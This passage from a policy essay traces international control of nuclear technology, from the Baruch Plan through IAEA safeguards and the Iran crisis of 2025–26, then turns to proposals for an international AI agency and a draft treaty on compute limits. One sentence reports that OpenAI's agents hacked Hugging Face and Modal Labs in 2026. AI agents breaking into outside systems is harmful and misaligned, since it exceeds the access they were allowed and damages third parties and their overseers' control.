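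Spying made agreement harder. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946 and reduced American support for sharing anything. The American offer was also probably worth less to Moscow than Baruch supposed, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the bomb project, had already given Soviet agents some of the knowledge that the plan would have released in stages.

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for the main principles of the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a US government chronology reproduced by ICAAD. Gromyko asked again that morning for an early ban, and the majority replied that a ban belonged in a complete treaty on control, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The recommended terms, in a text held by the National Library of New Zealand, allowed no veto over inspection or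 punishment.

Truman congratulated Baruch on winning by "ten to nothing" (Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*). But the recommendation went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and without Soviet consent there was no agreement to enforce. The plan had conditional support from the United States, the leading atomic power, and the votes of nine other countries, but not the support of the Soviet Union, the country best able to build its own bomb, which tested one in August 1949.

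### Whether the plan would have ended sovereignty

Baruch dismissed objections based on sovereignty as isolationism under a new name. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that an agency with such wide powers would interfere in the economic life of its members and was incompatible with their sovereignty. Americans could have raised the same objection, since the Authority would have taken over the huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State.

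Hans Morgenthau used the plan in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) to ask when international control takes sovereignty away. He argued that a country loses its sovereignty when someone else has the last word on the law within its territory. One treaty clause would be enough to do this, but a country could sign any number of treaties on postage, fishing and tariffs and remain sovereign if none of them did.

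By this test the plan looks very different from a postal union. A majority of foreign governments could have overruled a country on what happened in atomic plants on its own soil, and the matter concerned the most powerful weapon in existence. Morgenthau also denied that sovereignty could be divided, because if two authorities disagree, one must prevail. He therefore thought people who spoke of giving up "part" of a country's sovereignty for the sake of peace were hiding the real choice.

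The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). The essay was aimed at people who wanted a global constitution, but it applies to any common authority with power to punish its members. Niebuhr argued that governments cannot create a community by decree. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers because most people already accept the law, and they accept it because they share a history, habits and some trust. The American states, for example, had fought a war together before they wrote their constitution. He added that peoples had often united out of fear of a common enemy but never out of fear of one another, as many supporters of the Baruch Plan hoped nations would.

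The usual reply is that every treaty limits what a state may do without ending its sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League's court, gave the classic statement of this argument in 1923. Germany had barred the steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions for Poland, from the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles kept the canal open. The judges ruled against Germany and refused to treat such a promise as an abandonment of sovereignty. They said that a state's ability to bind itself is part of its sovereignty. *The New Sovereignty* (Chayes and Chayes, 1995) goes further, arguing that for most states sovereignty now consists largely of being a member in good standing of the organizations that manage international affairs.

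Morgenthau could accept the *Wimbledon* ruling because Germany still operated the canal. The European Union is a harder case for him, because its members accept majority votes on many subjects and the resulting decisions can become law on their territory. Yet Britain left in 2020 because its own voters and parliament chose to, so it seems to have kept final authority throughout its membership.

His test also gives different answers for the two American versions of the plan. The consultants admitted that any country could seize the plants on its soil and that a UN guard would be little more than a token, so a government with plants would have made a large promise but kept the physical means to break it. Baruch's version came closer to removing sovereignty, because the other members could have ordered punishment without the violator's consent. But the Authority would have had no army, so other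 states would still have had to carry out any serious punishment.

The UN Charter already let the Security Council impose sanctions on any member that did not have a veto. Belgium and Brazil had accepted this in 1945, and few people thought it ended their sovereignty. Baruch asked the five permanent members to accept something close to what every other member had accepted for threats to peace in general, but only for atomic energy.

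So Morgenthau probably exaggerated in saying that such a clause would end sovereignty, but he was right that great powers would resist it. Niebuhr helps explain why. The United States would have lost little by giving up the veto in 1946, because most UN members were friendly to it. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised Gromyko's delegation, expected that any controlling body would in practice be American. Governments tend to accept majority rule more readily when they expect to be in the majority, and American officials have since rejected global governance of AI.

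### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation for the plan's failure is that Stalin would never have let inspectors in. Zaidi and Dafoe find that historians largely agree he was committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That is a late recollection, but Soviet documents suggest the same. The introduction to the University of Maryland's collection of these documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

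There is some evidence against this view. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed regular international inspection of atomic plants, somewhat like the system the IAEA later ran. But countries would have kept the plants, the arrangement the consultants had rejected, and the talks had nearly failed by then. It is hard to tell whether Stalin would have honoured the offer.

Other critics blame the United States for wanting to keep its lead until the very end, and much in American records supports them. In August 1946, two months after Baruch's speech, his delegation and its military advisers had still not settled whether any bombs should remain under the plan, according to the US Department of State's atomic energy files. A paper in the department's disarmament files for 1947 recommended that no commitment to reduce weapons take effect until governments had concluded the peace treaties and given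 the UN effective forces of its own, which it never received.

Waiting looked safe because many American officials thought they had plenty of time. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. If Truman had believed Bush and Conant, he would have had more reason to make an early offer.

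A few historians suspect that nobody meant the plan to succeed. Shane Maddock calls it a propaganda ploy by Baruch, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. This may be true of the negotiators, but the people who designed the Authority seem to have believed in it, and Oppenheimer did not give up on the talks until 1947.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably enough to defeat any plan with serious inspection. But the American terms made it easy for him to refuse, because they required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while American factories kept producing bombs. The United States never promised to stop production on the day the treaty came into force, which would have been a better test of his intentions. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. They doubt that clearer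 thinking in Washington could have saved it, and look instead to larger departures from what happened, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945.

### Lessons for new technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI and other technologies in mind. They conclude that a frightening invention can make radical proposals respectable, though support for them may not last. Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information, as it did to Groves, and leads others into bad decisions. They also find that openness can conflict with security, because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other.

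They caution that AI differs from atomic energy in ways that limit the comparison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled atomic energy. Nuclear activity is also easier to verify, and its supply chain is easier to control. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful against a rival.

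One of their lessons is that realists, meaning policymakers who think first about national power, can support international control, and that their support may be crucial if it is to become policy. Groves is a good test of this. In January 1946 he told Congress that the United States needed either an enforceable ban on atomic weapons or the best, the biggest and the most of them. In March he signed the covering letter that recommended the consultants' report. But the letter let the United States decide later about ending bomb production, so he was risking very little.

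Baruch fits the lesson too. Truman picked him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and with Baruch in charge, an idea from five consultants became official American policy. Support from such men seems to have mattered in Washington. But winning it meant changing the plan, and the changes that made it safer for the United States gave the Soviet Union more reasons to reject it. Wilson had refused to accept similar changes from Lodge in 1920, and the United States stayed out of the League as a result. Truman accepted the changes to his plan, but nobody knows whether they would have satisfied the Senate, which never had a treaty to vote on.

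## The IAEA and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty

When international control of atomic energy returned in the 1950s, countries kept their own plants and inspectors checked how they used them. The American consultants of 1946 had rejected this approach. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 later required nearly every country without nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

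In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than thirty countries have explored acquiring them, but only nine have them today. Realists and institutionalists can both cite this result as support for their views, because the non-proliferation system has always combined international inspections with pressure from powerful states.

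### Why the superpowers built it together

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs by then, so American secrecy had failed. Soviet diplomats objected that spreading reactors would also spread the means of making bombs. They were right, but both superpowers were soon offering nuclear help. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarizes research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, describes how the rivals shared technology with allies such as France and China, then created the IAEA together to place safeguards on such help. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

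Early safeguards covered only particular plants or shipments, usually those whose supplier insisted on inspections, so a country could run an uninspected reactor beside an inspected one. France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both became harder for their superpower allies to influence. An ally with its own bomb might also draw its protector into a nuclear war.

The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. In the early 1960s the United States was offering its allies a share in a NATO nuclear fleet, and Soviet negotiators would not accept a treaty that allowed this. The United States eventually abandoned the plan. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the NPT but left the article on safeguards blank because they had not agreed on it.

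The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) call this collusion. In their theory, some states will give up nuclear weapons only under pressure, which the superpowers have to apply together. The superpowers can manage this only if most other states comply voluntarily, in exchange for something they want. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti says Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to Soviet fears about West Germany. On either account, both superpowers had their own reasons to want the treaty, so it had their support from the start.

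The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on non-proliferation through some of the worst years of the Cold War. According to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, they shared sensitive intelligence, worked out rules for nuclear exports and met regularly to discuss countries that worried either of them. Both were keeping an advantage over everyone else, not gaining at each other's expense, which helps explain why they cooperated more than Mearsheimer's emphasis on relative gains might suggest.

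### What the other states received

The NPT allows nuclear weapons only to states that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

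Many governments probably valued the treaty most because their neighbours would make the same promise and admit the same inspectors. A member can leave with three months' notice if it believes extraordinary circumstances threaten its supreme interests, according to Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and India has long objected that it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. In 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors, but not their military ones, so that other countries would not bear the whole commercial burden of inspections. The promise of disarmament has been the weakest part of the treaty. American and Russian arsenals shrank enormously after the 1980s, but the last treaty limiting them expired in 2026.

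### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A country with nuclear plants begins by declaring all its nuclear material and giving the IAEA the design of each plant. Inspectors visit to check the design, since an undeclared pipe could carry material past the measuring points. After that the operator keeps accounts, much as a shop compares its stock with its receipts. Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for as

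M = (B + R − S) − E

where B is the stock at the start of the period, R is what the plant received or produced, S is what it shipped or used up, and E is the stock measured at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg, it should have 510 kg. If inspectors find 508 kg, M is 2 kg.

A small M may be only measurement error, so the IAEA compares it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also sets targets for how quickly it should detect a diversion.

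| Material | Significant quantity | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, usually to between 3 and 5 per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for bombs. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235. At 25 kg each, that is between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is why Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* describes the stock as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched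 it further.

Accounting works best for things that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the measurement error can be larger than the amount of material needed for a bomb. If a factory processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and could measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors seal containers and install cameras in storage halls. If a seal is broken, somebody has to measure the contents again, although the break doesn't prove theft. On their visits, inspectors check the seals and camera records, count and weigh items, and take samples. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear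 inspectors immediate access*.

The IAEA's routine inspections cover nuclear material that a country has declared. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997 after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, helps inspectors look for what a country has left out. A government that accepts the protocol must report on activities from uranium mining to nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit other places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but the NPT does not require them to do so.

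### Where the agency's power ends

If inspectors find a problem, they report it to the director general, who reports to the Board of Governors. The Board consists of 35 member states, so politics influences its decisions. Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance. A finding of non-compliance means that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, but it does not prove that the state has a secret weapons programme.

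The Board can call on the state to correct the violation, and can cut off technical assistance if it does not. It can also recommend that the General Conference, where every member has a vote, suspend the state's membership rights. The agency's statute also requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force if none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Those five members are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes. The IAEA itself cannot fine a country, stop its trade or enter its facilities by force.

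### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In the 1980s Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. One of their methods, based on large electromagnets, was one that American scientists had used in the Second World War and most experts considered obsolete. The inspectors had few practical ways to look for undeclared work, and they found nothing seriously wrong.

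Suppliers and foreign governments also failed. Western companies had sold Iraq useful equipment, and several powerful governments favored Iraq in its war with Iran. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began rushing to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its inspected reactors, but the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted the effort.

The Security Council then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes as a condition of the ceasefire. IAEA inspectors could now go almost anywhere, often with help from American intelligence. In June 1991 they photographed trucks removing parts of the electromagnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Over the next few years they found and dismantled most of the nuclear programme. All three conditions held unusually well in this period. The great powers supported disarmament, Iraq's neighbours did little to obstruct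 it, and Iraq faced a ban on most oil exports and the threat of more bombing.

That agreement weakened during the 1990s, and inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991. The IAEA had done difficult work well and had been right, but its inspections had depended on American power, and it could not stop the United States from invading.

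### North Korea, 1993–2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, and had done so only once. Chemical analysis of samples from its laboratory indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over a few years. The IAEA then asked to inspect two sites that appeared in American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty.

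On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The United States considered bombing the reactor site, but a war would have exposed Seoul, South Korea's capital, to thousands of North Korean guns.

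In October 1994 the United States and North Korea made a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants in return for heavy fuel oil and two new reactors of a type less suited to producing material for bombs. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme, and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea broke the seals on the plants, expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 left the NPT. It argued that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993.

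The Board reported the matter to the Security Council again, but the Council did nothing beyond expressing concern. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. According to UN News (2025), the agency still monitors North Korea's nuclear activity from a distance.

The North Korean case is good evidence that coercive backing is a separate condition from verification. Inspectors caught the false declaration within months, thirteen years before the test. But China, the North's most important trading partner, feared North Korea's collapse more than its bomb, and military action looked too dangerous to everyone. The years of the freeze also suggest that payment can work for a while without much punishment, although North Korea still looked for another route to a bomb.

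### Iran until the nuclear deal ended

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. American intelligence and the IAEA came to believe that Iran had run a coordinated weapons programme until 2003, though Iran denies this. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, as MyJoyOnline recounts.

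By 2010 the Security Council had adopted four rounds of sanctions on Iran, with Russia and China voting in favour. The United States and the European Union then added much harsher measures against Iranian oil and banks. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stock of enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. In return, the other governments lifted many of the sanctions.

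The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. European governments wanted to continue, but their companies feared American penalties and stopped dealing with Iran. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, concludes from this history that enforcement depends on the preferences of individual states, especially superpowers, and that agreements are vulnerable to changes of leadership. He also noted that the deal had not fully dissolved, since other governments still supported it, but later events have made that more hopeful observation out of date. All three conditions held in 2015, but the United States, the strongest state, then withdrew its support, and nobody could impose comparable penalties on it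 for leaving.

### Iran from June 2025 to December 2026

Since 2019, the IAEA had been trying to explain traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes this as a second major investigation, after one that ran from 2002 to 2015. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June.

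Inspectors left Iran by the end of the month, and a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Massoud (2025) reports in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* that by late October inspectors were working at some sites but not at the three bombed plants. By then Britain, France and Germany had used a clause of the 2015 deal to restore the old UN sanctions, a step that Iran, Russia and China consider illegal. After the Board passed another critical resolution on 20 November, Iran ended the Cairo agreement, which it had not begun to carry out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

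The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that inspectors had recently visited only the site of the Bushehr power station, although Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. The agency could no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. In February, satellite images had shown vehicles regularly moving near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

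A June memorandum between the United States and Iran raised hopes of ending the war, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. But Iran gave inspectors no access all summer, according to a joint statement by four Western governments (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). The statement also admits that the Board had put off its duty to report Iran to the Security Council at meeting after meeting, hoping Iran would change course.

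The Board finally made the referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral brings no new sanctions by itself and that Russia and China could veto any that were proposed. Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month but saw no other facility. In November the agency reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

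At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

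Iran has a real grievance. The IAEA's members resolved decades ago that attacks on peaceful nuclear plants violate international law, and Grossi reminded the Board of this on the day Israel attacked, but the Board has not condemned Israel or the United States. Iran also fears that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. But danger does not fully explain its refusal to admit inspectors. The attacks of June 2025 did not hit 13 of its declared facilities, yet a year later Iran was also keeping inspectors out of most of these. It did admit inspectors to the Bushehr plant, where attacks had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. This may be partly because Russia supplies the plant's fuel.

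As of early December 2026, Iran remained a member of the NPT. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports that after the September referral, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave, and Mohsen Rezaei, a senior security official, called withdrawal a possible response to threats but said Iran would not build weapons. Members of parliament were still debating an exit in mid-November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)).

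### The review conference of 2026

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The conference in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a smaller agreement on procedure, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

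The five recognized nuclear powers did cooperate on one subject, disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe how they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. So the collusion of the 1960s has partly survived, but the five use it more to protect their own privileges than to enforce the duties of other states.

The failure changed no legal obligations. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties to the treaty, which will hold the next conference in 2031. But the split matters for enforcement, because the Security Council can act only if the same five governments agree.

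### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with a treaty that bans these weapons for everyone, including the great powers. Syria stayed out of the treaty until 2013, when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join and disarm. Within a year Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

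Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. Chemical attacks continued, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several, including a sarin attack in 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate that year. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, but Russia's support protected it from stronger action by the Security Council, as Wasil notes. The treaty and the inspectors were much the same in 2013 and 2017, so Syria's behaviour in those years is a useful comparison. Russia helped to make Syria disarm while American strikes seemed likely, but afterwards shielded it from punishment.

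### Measuring the treaty's effect

Successes are harder to see than failures like these, so researchers have used statistics to look for them. These studies face the same selection problem that von Stein found with the International Monetary Fund's rule on foreign payments, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join the NPT.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) studied which countries started nuclear weapons programmes, or acquired weapons, in each year from 1939 to 1992, accounting for their wealth, technology and security. They found that NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) addressed the selection problem more directly by estimating how inclined governments were to accept such commitments, and still found that membership made a weapons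 programme less likely.

This result is probably the best statistical evidence for the treaty, but nobody can observe a government's inclinations directly. Few countries have tried to build a nuclear bomb, so a handful of cases can change an estimate. Some countries joined the treaty while planning to cheat, which would make the treaty look less effective than it is for honest members.

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests another problem with comparing treaty members to non-members. If the superpowers also press non-members to give up their nuclear ambitions, the treaty system restrains both groups, and the comparison will miss part of its effect. They studied how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or comply, and concluded that the system has substantially reduced proliferation, but largely because of superpower enforcement.

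### Guarantees, export controls and inspectors

American protection explains several of the most important non-proliferation successes. South Korea tried to buy a French plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s but gave up after the United States threatened their alliance. Taiwan stopped secret nuclear work under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988. Both were NPT members at the time, so membership alone hadn't been enough to stop them. Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of American policy primarily to American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, which changed what other states could expect to gain from a bomb.

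Nicholas Miller's research on sanctions (2014) supports this view. Countries that depend heavily on the United States rarely start a nuclear weapons programme, because they expect penalties. Those that go ahead, such as North Korea, have less to lose, so the sanctions actually imposed often fail. Judging coercion only by those cases would underestimate its effect.

Export controls have worked mainly by delaying weapons programs. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules, and since 1992 they have generally required full safeguards before selling a reactor. This gives countries a commercial reason to accept inspectors. But a Pakistani engineer, A. Q. Khan, ran a network that sold enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and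 in 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India at American urging.

Other successes owe less to American power. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes and no American promise to protect either from the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, with the IAEA checking as well, and both later joined the NPT. South Africa dismantled six bombs as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, then let the IAEA examine its records and sites. In these cases, changes at home and in the region led governments to forgo nuclear weapons, but inspectors made those decisions believable to other countries, which is close to the purpose Keohane and Martin say institutions serve.

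American pressure also works better with information that other governments trust. Before the Iraq war, American intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, while the IAEA was right. Even so, when countries that badly wanted a bomb stopped pursuing one, it was mostly because of what powerful states offered or threatened. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the safeguards system as strong on accountability but weaker on correction, because the agency often identifies non-compliance that nobody then remedies.

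### Whether attacks make countries less willing to be inspected

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, when Iraq was an NPT member and the reactor was under safeguards. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, finds that the attack turned a hesitant and disorganized effort into a determined secret one. The strike removed one possible source of plutonium but encouraged Iraq to work where inspectors did not go.

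Members of the IAEA rejected Israel's credentials the following year, and the United States responded by withholding its contributions for several months. Iran still cites this episode, and Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iranian diplomats accuse Washington of threatening the agency's budget to protect Israel from suspension. Support from a powerful member can therefore also limit whom the agency is willing to criticize.

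Syria is evidence on the other side. In 2007 Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. An attack may end a programme if the country is weak and has only one important site. Iran is larger, its scientists know how to enrich uranium, and much of its uranium stock has been out of inspectors' sight since June 2025.

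Iranian lawmakers now argue that the NPT failed to protect inspected plants from attack by nuclear-armed states (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Other governments may notice that nobody has bombed North Korea's plants since it left the treaty and tested a weapon, though its artillery near Seoul already protected it before then. They may also notice that Iran's years of evading inspectors ended in two wars, which is a reason to cooperate early.

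Other countries have shown little sign so far of restricting inspections. The IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 179 states for 2025, the year of the first attacks. But most of these states have no plants that anyone would want to bomb, so they risk little by letting inspectors in. The reactions that matter most are those of the few governments that could build a nuclear weapon and have powerful enemies. They could stay in the treaty but become less open, by refusing the Additional Protocol or declaring new plants as late as possible.

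## Proposals for an AI agency with inspectors and sanctions

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually copy the IAEA's use of inspectors, and some add penalties that the IAEA cannot impose. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, was an early and influential example. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The paper proposed an international authority to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers release them. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them law.

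The founders also suggested that governments could agree to limit how fast AI improves each year. They did not want to stop superintelligence altogether, and thought that doing so would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

### From an inspection agency to a way of slowing down

OpenAI now seems less enthusiastic about a single agency. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) discusses working with several governments, for example through their AI safety institutes, but does not mention a body like the IAEA.

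The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 revived interest in international control. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A week after OpenAI disclosed it, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. Since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

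Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what the tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one signatory from Google who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

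OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter's aim, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), went a little further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not propose an inspection agency. These statements are only modest evidence of support, because a company gives up little by offering to slow down if all its rivals do the same, and companies can't sign treaties.

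### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence rather than just slow it. The halt could last decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

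Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would lead a coalition of member countries. An Executive Council would set policy and adopt the budget. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. They could admit other countries later. The Council would appoint a director-general for four years to run the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work. The director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

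The treaty measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It measures chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
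| Any training | Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

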